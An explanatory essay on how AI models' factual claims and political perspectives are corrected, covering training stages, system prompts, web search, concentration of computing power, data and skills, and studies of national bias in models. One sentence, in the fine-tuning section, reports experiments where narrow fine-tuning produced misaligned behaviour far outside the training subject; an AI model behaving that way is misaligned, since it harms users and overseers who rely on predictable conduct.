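# Who gets to correct what AI models believe: training capacity and participation

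## What is a model's worldview, and how is it corrected?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. To make one, a developer runs a very large collection of text through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions improve. The model's answers about an election, a border or a medicine come largely from this training and from any instructions and documents it receives with the question.

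Some of those answers are wrong and others are contested. Changing them can take training capacity, meaning the computing power, data, skilled staff and access to weights needed to train or retrain a model. A few firms and countries hold most of this capacity. Some corrections need only one sentence in a model's instructions, while others require building the model again, so who can correct a model depends a good deal on what they want to change.

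### Worldview, error and perspective

A model's worldview is the set of factual claims, framings and value judgments that it tends to express. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a model's beliefs about what reality is and how it works. In that paper, a model has a belief if treating it as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Both definitions leave open whether models are conscious.

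An error is an output that conflicts with a fact that someone can check. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbot models about voting in ten US states. They collected 2,400 answers in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. In two of the answers, Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave the date of the midterm election as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November.

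A perspective is a stance on a matter where informed people disagree and no check settles it. South Korea and Japan, for example, both claim a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested a Korean, a Chinese and a Japanese model on this and three other East Asian disputes, in four languages. The Korean model consistently favoured Korea's position, the Chinese model generally favoured China's, and the Japanese model took no clear side. The language of the question also affected the answers, and questions in Korean often drew answers aligned with Korea.

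One answer can contain both a factual claim and a disputed one. South Korea administers the islets, and a model that denies this has made an error. Which country they rightfully belong to is disputed, and so, to some extent, is which name to put first. The difference matters for correction because when a user complains about an election date, the user and the developer can check the same official calendar. No such reference settles the dispute over the islets, so whoever decides how to change the model's answer also decides what counts as an improvement.

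### Where a change can go in

Training begins with pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the whole training process for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining collection of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens of selected text and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

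Pretraining sets a model's initial weights, and with them most of the facts and descriptions the model can draw on. A change at this stage lasts as long as the model and carries over to everything built on it, but does not affect models that already exist. If a developer removes a false account of a war from its pretraining data today, the correction first takes effect in the next model it pretrains. The developer chooses the data, and outsiders can influence it only indirectly, by publishing text or blocking the programs that collect text.

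In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a product by training it further on example answers, ratings or written principles, so that it behaves as the developer wants. Large developers describe the behaviour they want in a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion, less than one per cent of that number, in post-training.

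Post-training can still have a large effect on a model's worldview. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave an 18-item psychological questionnaire to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The questionnaire measures how far someone believes that the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and its human norms came from 5,171 adults. The base model scored within the typical human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three, below that range, and did not differ on "enticing". The study tested only one pair of models, and a questionnaire written for people may measure something else in a machine. But both versions come from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone cannot explain the gap. A post-training change lasts for the life of that version of the model, and only the developer and anyone else who holds the base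 model's weights can make one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. The technique resembles part of post-training, but in practice different people do it. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, so a university, a ministry or a hobbyist can fine-tune it without seeking approval for a particular correction. A developer that keeps its weights private can offer fine-tuning as a paid service on its own terms, or refuse to offer it. The change affects only the fine-tuned copy, so everyone using the original still gets the old answer, and the work has to be repeated when a new model comes out. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on narrow material produced misaligned behaviour far outside the subject of the training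 data.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. It can change a model's behaviour without training, so the weights stay the same. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps start every conversation with one, both to supply information such as the current date and to encourage certain behaviours. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, and an instruction works only as long as it stays in the prompt. The revisions do not apply to the API, through which other firms' software uses Claude. Those firms can write their own prompts, and users can add instructions in the conversation, within limits that the model's developer sets.

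One fact about the US presidency moved between these levels, from the system prompt to the training data. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts that Anthropic published for the two models. The February model's prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. The April model had a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, so Anthropic no longer needed the line and removed it.

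Prompts can carry framing along with facts. In August, Willison (2026) quoted a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about events later than the model's training data. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them. The notice also instructs the model to give a fair account of the controls without sharing personal opinions, and to point to Anthropic's own statement. The instruction may well be sensible, but Anthropic was a party to this political matter and wrote, in one paragraph, both the facts and the approach its model should take. Outsiders can read this paragraph because Anthropic published it, but Willison reported in September that crucial portions of Claude's system prompt remain unpublished.

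Some prompts seem to shift a model's worldview more than others. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models in one sentence that they were philosophers or AI agents, scores on the 18-item questionnaire did not change. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and "boundless care" moderately raised the scores for seeing the world as safe and as alive. The researchers suggest that changes to the weights may be more robust, but they did not test this by retraining a model.

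Web search at the time of answering is the shallowest place to correct a model, because it changes only the answer being written. The software fetches pages and adds text from them to the model's input, and the model answers from that text. The next user's search may bring up other pages. The developer controls when the model searches and how it picks its sources, while website owners control what is there to find and whether a chatbot may read it. Outsiders can therefore change what a chatbot can retrieve without training the model or getting the developer's permission, as a county election office does when it updates its page.

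Web search is a less dependable way to correct a model than it sounds. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports on a test with more than 600 questions about the US midterms, in which two Claude models ran a search 92% and 95% of the time. But a model can search without finding the right page, and Muse Spark gave its wrong election dates even with web search available. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that only a third of answers citing no source were complete, probably because in some cases the model had not searched. In Arizona, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched ballot signature (five business days, where the 2026 rule allows five calendar days). When nearly every model makes the same mistake, the more likely cause is a lack of current pages that are easy to find.

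Chatbots did worse in the 2026 Quebec election. In *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*, The Canadian Press (2026) reported testimony from McGill University researchers who had tracked chatbots during the campaign. Almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their content. In the last three weeks, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a single hobby website, built with AI and full of errors. The researchers saw no bad intent in the site, the chatbots or the newsrooms, which had their own reasons for withholding their work. Together, however, they left the search tool with poor material, and OpenAI could not have restored the missing news reporting by adding computing power.

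### The five steps of a correction

A correction is any deliberate change to a model or its instructions meant to alter what it says. By this definition, a correction need not be an improvement, so a censor who makes a chatbot stop mentioning a massacre has corrected it. Every correction has five steps: someone notices an output, someone reports it, someone decides what should change, someone makes the change, and someone checks the result.

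Noticing an error in a chatbot's answer takes knowledge of the subject and access to the chatbot. Braeden Caley, a Liberal member of Canada's parliament, told the committee that heard the Quebec testimony that a chatbot had been sending people who wanted to volunteer for him to a Conservative campaign office. Someone unfamiliar with his campaign would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

He said the company was "actually very helpful in solving" his campaign's problem "once it was reported", according to The Canadian Press. Most users have a more limited channel, such as the thumbs-down button under each of Claude's answers. De la Fuente and colleagues traced many of the errors they found to specific sources that somebody could correct, and asked developers to set up clearer channels for election officials and researchers. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*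 describes how the research group AlgorithmWatch brought about substantial improvements in the German-language election safeguards of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while working on the 2024 German state elections. The group couldn't investigate other chatbots to the same extent because of barriers to data access.

The developer usually makes the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one company's process in unusual detail. Any employee can comment on the specification or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group from research, product, policy, legal and other departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public does not approve them. This hardly matters when the correction is to a wrong date, because nobody at the company wants the date to be wrong, but it matters for a disputed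 territory, where approving a change means deciding what counts as correct.

Of the steps in correcting a model, only making the change needs training capacity, and only when the change goes into the weights. Editing a system prompt requires permission, and correcting a web page requires the page's owner to act. Even a developer with ample training capacity does not get immediate results from training. OpenAI usually writes its specification for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. It acknowledges that training can lag behind the specification, accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, or produce the right answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

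The last step is therefore to check whether the correction worked. Any user can do this by asking the question again, but a single good answer proves little. Utah asks voters for four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, and in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by verifying the signature. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback when the question was about the digits, but only 4 of 36 answers explained it in response to three broader questions about voting by mail. Someone who fixed the Utah answer and tested it only with the direct question could easily assume that answers to the broader questions were fixed too.

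Outsiders who test a model through the API can also miss corrections that Anthropic makes in the system prompt for its apps. Researchers often use the API because it lets them automate the questions, as de la Fuente and colleagues did for five of their six models. Developers can test more widely. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of its specification's statements as possible, and uses it to see where its models depart from the text. Such testing takes some computing power, and Ettinger and colleagues note that repeated evaluation used a larger share of computing power in post-training than in pretraining. An outsider checking a handful of answers needs almost none.

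### What a change costs

The gap between a small change to the weights and a new foundation is easiest to see in numbers. A standard rule of thumb is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. The following example is illustrative and describes no particular company's bill. It assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

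| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 100 million |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | about 4.4 million | about 29 |
| Cost | about $9 million | about $60 |

The model is the same size in both columns, so the whole difference, a factor of 150,000, comes from the amount of text.

The assumed speed is realistic for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which by the rule is about 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second. Real runs also lose time. At the assumed speed, the model's main pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 730,000 chip-hours, but going by the durations they report, it took about 980,000, including crashes and other engineering trouble. They estimate that the whole 56-day effort cost $2.75 million,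 also at $2 per chip-hour. It included about 47 days of pretraining and related stages and 9 of post-training. The estimate excludes the research that produced the recipe.

The $60 estimate is more optimistic than the $9 million one. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model this size needs more than one chip, so the job requires renting a cluster for a couple of hours, and the chips may run less efficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained for about €500,000, reports that post-training took roughly 4,000 of the model's 250,000 chip-hours, with the chips running well below 10% of their theoretical peak. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% in pretraining. At 10%, the $60 job would cost about $240, and several failed attempts would multiply that, but a local newspaper could still afford it.

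For small changes, the scarce things are good data, the weights and the authority to decide what goes into the version everyone else uses, and the newspaper may lack them. A hundred million tokens is roughly a thousand books, and somebody has to collect or write that text and make sure it is right, though a narrower correction could use much less. If the model is closed, the newspaper cannot fine-tune it unless the developer agrees. Even with an open-weight model, the newspaper's version reaches only the people who choose to use it. Changing the foundations also requires large-scale computing, and frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, cost far more than the $9 million in the example.

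## Who has the computing power, data and skill to train models?

The $9 million training run in the example takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. A university with 100 Nvidia H100 chips would need five years to complete it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. With that much, OpenAI could in principle do the same amount of computing in under three hours.

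Computing power is the easiest part of training capacity to measure, but data and skill are distributed differently. Anyone can download trillions of tokens of web text, and universities still write most AI research papers. But web text and research skill don't give outsiders OpenAI's records of what its users ask, or a frontier model to experiment on.

### Computing power

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has fallen over time.

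Companies don't publish full lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip sellers report. It estimates how many chips that revenue represents, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to an H100's. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation repeatedly with different plausible values and publishes the middle result with a range. For Google's own chips, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

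The shares are based on chips' peak speed rather than their speed in use, and they count a chip once the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone can use it. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Correcting for these problems could move the shares by some percentage points, but is unlikely to close the gap between 71% and 5%.

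However, chip ownership doesn't reliably show who trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's ownership figures count the chips Anthropic rents from Amazon as Amazon's. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Google and Meta own far more hardware than their AI labs use, because both also run systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents chips to other firms.

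Epoch AI therefore also estimates use, mainly from the electrical power that developers say their data centres have, along with financial filings and analysts' figures. Its middle estimates for the five leading labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about 20 million if every chip sold is counted and about 16 million if only working chips are. The five labs would have used 31% of the first total or 38% of the second. The second total assumes that chips take three months to install. If they take six, it falls to 12 million and the labs' share rises to about half.

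A third way to count computing power is by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

| Counted by | Whose share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Five US companies | 71% |
| Owner | Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Location | United States | 72% |
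| Location | China | about 10% |
| User | Five leading labs | 31–38%, possibly half |

The 71% and 72% figures are close by coincidence, since the five companies also have data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. China's share is about twice as large by location as by ownership, which smuggling may partly explain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of the country's total.

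The company that uses the chips has the most influence over how a model is corrected, even when another company owns them. Amazon supplies chips to Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic writes Claude's constitution and its system prompt. A chip owner has less direct influence. It can raise the price or give the capacity to someone else. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider. A customer who switches chatbots because of a bad answer may therefore still be relying on the same data centres.

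A lab uses only part of its computing power for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. Of the five steps of a correction, a shortage of chips mainly delays the fourth, making the change, and to a lesser extent the fifth, checking it.

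### Who turns chips into models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. US organisations took part in 50 of them, Chinese ones in 30 and South Korean ones in 5. Organisations from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom took part in one each.

Chinese organisations helped to make nearly a third of the year's notable models, while Chinese companies owned about a twentieth of the computing power. Rented and smuggled chips narrow this gap but do not close it. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or being highly cited, so the count may leave out a small national model that does its job well. A model with authors in two countries counts for both.

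The division by sector is sharper. Companies made 87 of the 95 models on their own, universities made one, and five were joint projects. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 44% of the models. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code, so even a well-equipped outsider could not repeat the training of most models to find out where a mistaken answer came from.

### Data

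Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 71% figure for training data. But a lack of raw text isn't what keeps universities from pretraining large models. Many developers start from public web text, which outsiders can examine. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) mentions one public collection of more than 240 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as the $9 million example uses.

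The public text favors English, though. Wilson and colleagues found that about 42% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that developers widely use for training, were in English, while about 18% of the world's people speak it. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish were under-represented. They found a stronger tilt toward English on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. English-only datasets made up 57% of the volume there, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%.

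Developers seem to increase the share of English further when they choose training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had widely used open-weight models each generate 100,000 passages with no prompt, then counted the languages. They assumed that a model's unprompted output roughly matches the language proportions of its training data. English made up a much larger share of these passages than of Common Crawl. The method is indirect, but they tested it on Llama 2, whose language mix Meta has published (about 90% English). The estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model.

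More computing power does not make up for missing text. Takase and Honda compared models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start with foreign models later trained further on Japanese. In both groups, scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing used to train on Japanese text. Sarashina2.2, a model with 3 billion parameters and a large share of Japanese in its training, scored 52 on one such test, against 27 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the larger model scored higher, 76 to 60. The fit across models was loose, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. If the pattern holds, models from a firm with a huge general budget and little Japanese text will keep making mistakes about Japan that a much smaller developer's models avoid.

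Outsiders have some influence over the public part of the data. Common Crawl asks speakers of languages other than English to submit websites they know, so its software can find more text in those languages. Each developer still decides how much of that text to use.

Other data is for sale or not available at all. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles, and Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organisations by the middle of that year. Stanford HAI links such deals to a shrinking supply of openly available text. If the best news archives come to require licences, developers that can pay for them will have better material for correcting their models on current affairs than those that cannot.

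Conversation data is even harder for outsiders to obtain. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and their questions, complaints and follow-up corrections show where its models fail. Marciniak describes how a large firm can build a model into its own software, gather data from its use and use that data to improve the next product. His article reviews other work and does not measure how much this improves a model. The advantage in finding errors is easier to see, because an election office can test the questions it thinks of, while the developer can look through the questions voters actually asked. Concentrated conversation data therefore affects the first two steps of correction, noticing and reporting.

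### Skill

The people who could train or test models are more widely spread than the chips. In 2025, Stanford HAI used data on people who publish AI research, datasets or models to identify about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in the United Kingdom. Switzerland and Singapore had about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. The dataset excludes China, which leads the world in AI publications and citations, so it cannot show the US share of the world's talent. It may also miss specialists whose employers publish nothing.

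Most published AI research comes from universities. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by their authors' employers. Of the 28,370 with a clear affiliation, 65% came from universities alone, 9% from companies alone, and 26% from both together. In a hand-checked sample of the papers with unclear affiliations, 62% were also purely academic.

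Universities have the people but made only one notable model on their own in 2025. Lack of money explains much of this. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a comparison in which the US government's funding for non-defence academic AI research was $1.5 billion, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026 alone. Academics can join a company, work with one or study smaller models. Joint papers by academic and industry researchers became more common at leading AI conferences from 2018, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

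Many academics also study companies' models from outside. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language technology published between 2018 and June 2026 for *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026). They used a language model to list the models each paper used, and the lists were about 95% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. Of the papers since 2023, 48% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those papers used an OpenAI model.

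This dependence weakens the last step of correction. About 72% of the papers that used these closed models relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34% on at least one that was already shut down. If a researcher showed in 2023 that a model got a fact wrong, and the developer has since shut that version down, nobody can ask it the same question again and compare its answer with the new model's. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so it is often unclear what was tested.

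Few people can train frontier models, which slows deep changes to them. This shortage matters much less for noticing an error, which takes knowledge of the subject, or for deciding what a model should say, which takes control of the model.

### Is concentration rising?

Ownership of chips has become more concentrated. Five companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% to 71% in under two years, a large increase, leaving everyone else with 29% instead of 37%. But the total grew so fast that everyone else still had far more computing power than before. Applied to Stanford HAI's world totals of 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 and 17.1 million in late 2025, those shares imply that computing power outside the five companies grew from about 0.9 million to about 5 million. An outsider in 2026 can probably train a model that it could not have trained in 2024, even as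 it falls further behind the largest firms. Growth has since continued, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the doubling time of new capacity at nine months.

The use of computing power may be concentrating as well. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs with a 20% share. If their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years. Epoch AI calls its estimates of use tentative and thinks the record is too short to establish a trend.

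Public text is becoming somewhat less English. English fell from 63.6% of websites in January 2022 to 49.4% in January 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, though it had risen for several years before that. On Hugging Face, English-only datasets made up 79% of all downloads to date and 68% of those in November 2025. But licensing deals and conversation data favour the largest firms, and outsiders cannot measure by how much.

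*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, though other researchers cite them more. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of models was spread across research institutions, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one institution accounts for all use). For closed models, the figure fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, close to the 0.81 for older and much smaller models that nearly any laboratory can run. For open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, which need several expensive chips, it was still 0.90. Moves of AI researchers to the United States, the country with the most chips, have fallen by 89% since 2017.

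Stanford HAI lists 20 organisations with a notable model in 2025, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and LG in South Korea. Those who doubt that a few firms will keep control can point to this competition. It lets dissatisfied users switch to another model, but it does much less to help someone who wants to change ChatGPT's answers.

Training a model to a given level of ability is also getting cheaper. Stanford HAI calls a version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters comparable on several tests to Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, which has nearly 90 times as many, though Stanford HAI's published mathematics scores are 78% for Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. The whole Olmo effort cost a few million dollars, which a research institute or a small country can raise.

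Open-weight models do more than anything else to let people who don't own many chips change a model. They are some months behind the best closed models. Of the papers since 2023 in Dong and colleagues' collection, 54% used at least one open-weight model, more than used a closed model from the three big firms. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them, and can repeat a test years later even if the developer has shut the model down. Most of this work uses small models, with a median of 8 billion parameters, and two thirds of the papers with an open-weight model used one of Meta's. A laboratory that downloads Llama 2 avoids the cost of pretraining but inherits Meta's choice of training text, nine tenths of which is in English.

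## Whose views do models express, and where in training do they come from?

Post-training is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining. A laboratory that fine-tunes Llama 2 is therefore more limited by Meta's choice of text if the perspective it wants to change came from pretraining. Two studies from 2026 point to different stages of training as the source of a model's perspectives, and both can be right.

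### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared the politics of 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The study had the models describe 3,991 politically relevant people rather than asking the models for their opinions. It appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

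The researchers first gave a model an ordinary request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. They also tagged each person with political positions, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of the European Union. For each combination of model and language, they averaged the ratings by tag to produce a profile of 61 numbers.

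The profiles differed by the developer's region. Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries rated the same kinds of people lower, and their profiles differed most from the rest. Chinese models were especially negative about critics of China. Across all models, prompts in Chinese also produced lower ratings for China's critics than prompts in other languages.

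The two effects add up. Compared with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, US models prompted in English were most favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave relatively higher ratings mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

That comparison changes the developer and the language together, so it can't separate their effects. Comparing models from the same country is more informative. When prompted in English, Google's and xAI's models had significantly different profiles. When prompted in Chinese, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe. Neither country nor prompt language can explain these gaps, so the companies must have done something differently. Buyl and colleagues did not try to find out what, because most developers disclose too little. It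 could be the choice of pretraining text, the post-training or, in China, a different way of following the government's rules on model output.

One weakness of the method is that each model graded its own writing, so a rating depends on how the model interprets a description as well as how it wrote it. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter at the scale on which people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

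Other tests also find that a developer's country matters, though their results are less consistent. Loaiza (2025) found that six models generally rated countries' press freedom lower than a human benchmark did, but five of them rated their home country more favourably than that pattern would predict. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight newer models to translate a recipe into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming a language. The four Chinese models made similar choices to one another. But when GPT-5 translated at all, its choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models, and no model defaulted to its developer's own language. Russian was the most common choice for nearly every model, which may reflect how often the training text links Russian with conflict rather than a political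 judgment.

### The evidence for post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models, three from Western developers (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model then had to choose which country acted more justifiably by answering "A" or "B".

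The researchers swapped the order of the countries and their roles in the story, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should switch its answer when the question is reversed. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced this switch reliably enough to be included in the main results.

They measured the probability that a model gave to each letter and reported it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. To convert back:

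odds = e^(log-odds)

Zero means even odds, and a positive score means the model favours China. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 in English, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or about a 46% chance of siding with China. The post-trained version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The odds were about 21 times higher after post-training.

| Chinese model | Base, log-odds | Post-trained, log-odds | Base, odds for China | Post-trained, odds for China |
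|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | -0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 | 18 |
| Baichuan 2 | -0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| GLM 4 | -1.47 | -0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Yi 1.5 | -0.47 | -0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

After post-training, three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models moved away from it. Bladon and Bent count this as six of seven models shifting in the direction associated with their developer, which for the Western models means against China. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Post-trained Mistral was also unfavourable to France when prompted in English (-1.46), and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

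Six out of seven is also weak evidence by itself. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), and researchers usually ask for less than one in twenty. A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, passes that threshold (p = 0.032). However, both tests include GLM, whose supposed base model behaves as if it had already had some post-training. Bladon and Bent leave GLM out when they say that base models are near neutral. Without it, the count here is five of six, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

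"Near neutral" also slightly overstates how balanced the six other base models were. They scored between -0.73 and -0.15, and -0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Mistral's base model put almost none of its probability on either letter, so its score is very weak evidence of any leaning.

A bigger problem is that a base model may have leanings this test does not bring out. An even split between "A" and "B" might mean it has no preference, or that it does not connect the letters with the story the way a chatbot does. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether post-training creates the leaning or makes an existing one measurable. They think the Qwen result favours the view that post-training creates it, since the base version put nearly all its probability on the two letters and still showed no preference.

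Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. The study also can't show which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether any developer intended them. Training a model to be helpful, or to refuse certain requests, could change how it treats countries as a side effect.

### The evidence for pretraining

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of how a government can influence models without intervening in their development. The government shapes what newspapers and websites publish, and developers then collect that text and train models on it.

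The Chinese government scripts some newspaper articles and promotes others through an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Researchers gathered about 730,000 of these articles and searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the subject.

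Developers don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so the second study tested indirectly whether it included the state material. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that material. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state material was therefore probably in their training data.

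The third study is the only one that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000, it answered "Is China an autocracy?" by describing China as a democratic country, whereas the original model called it autocratic.

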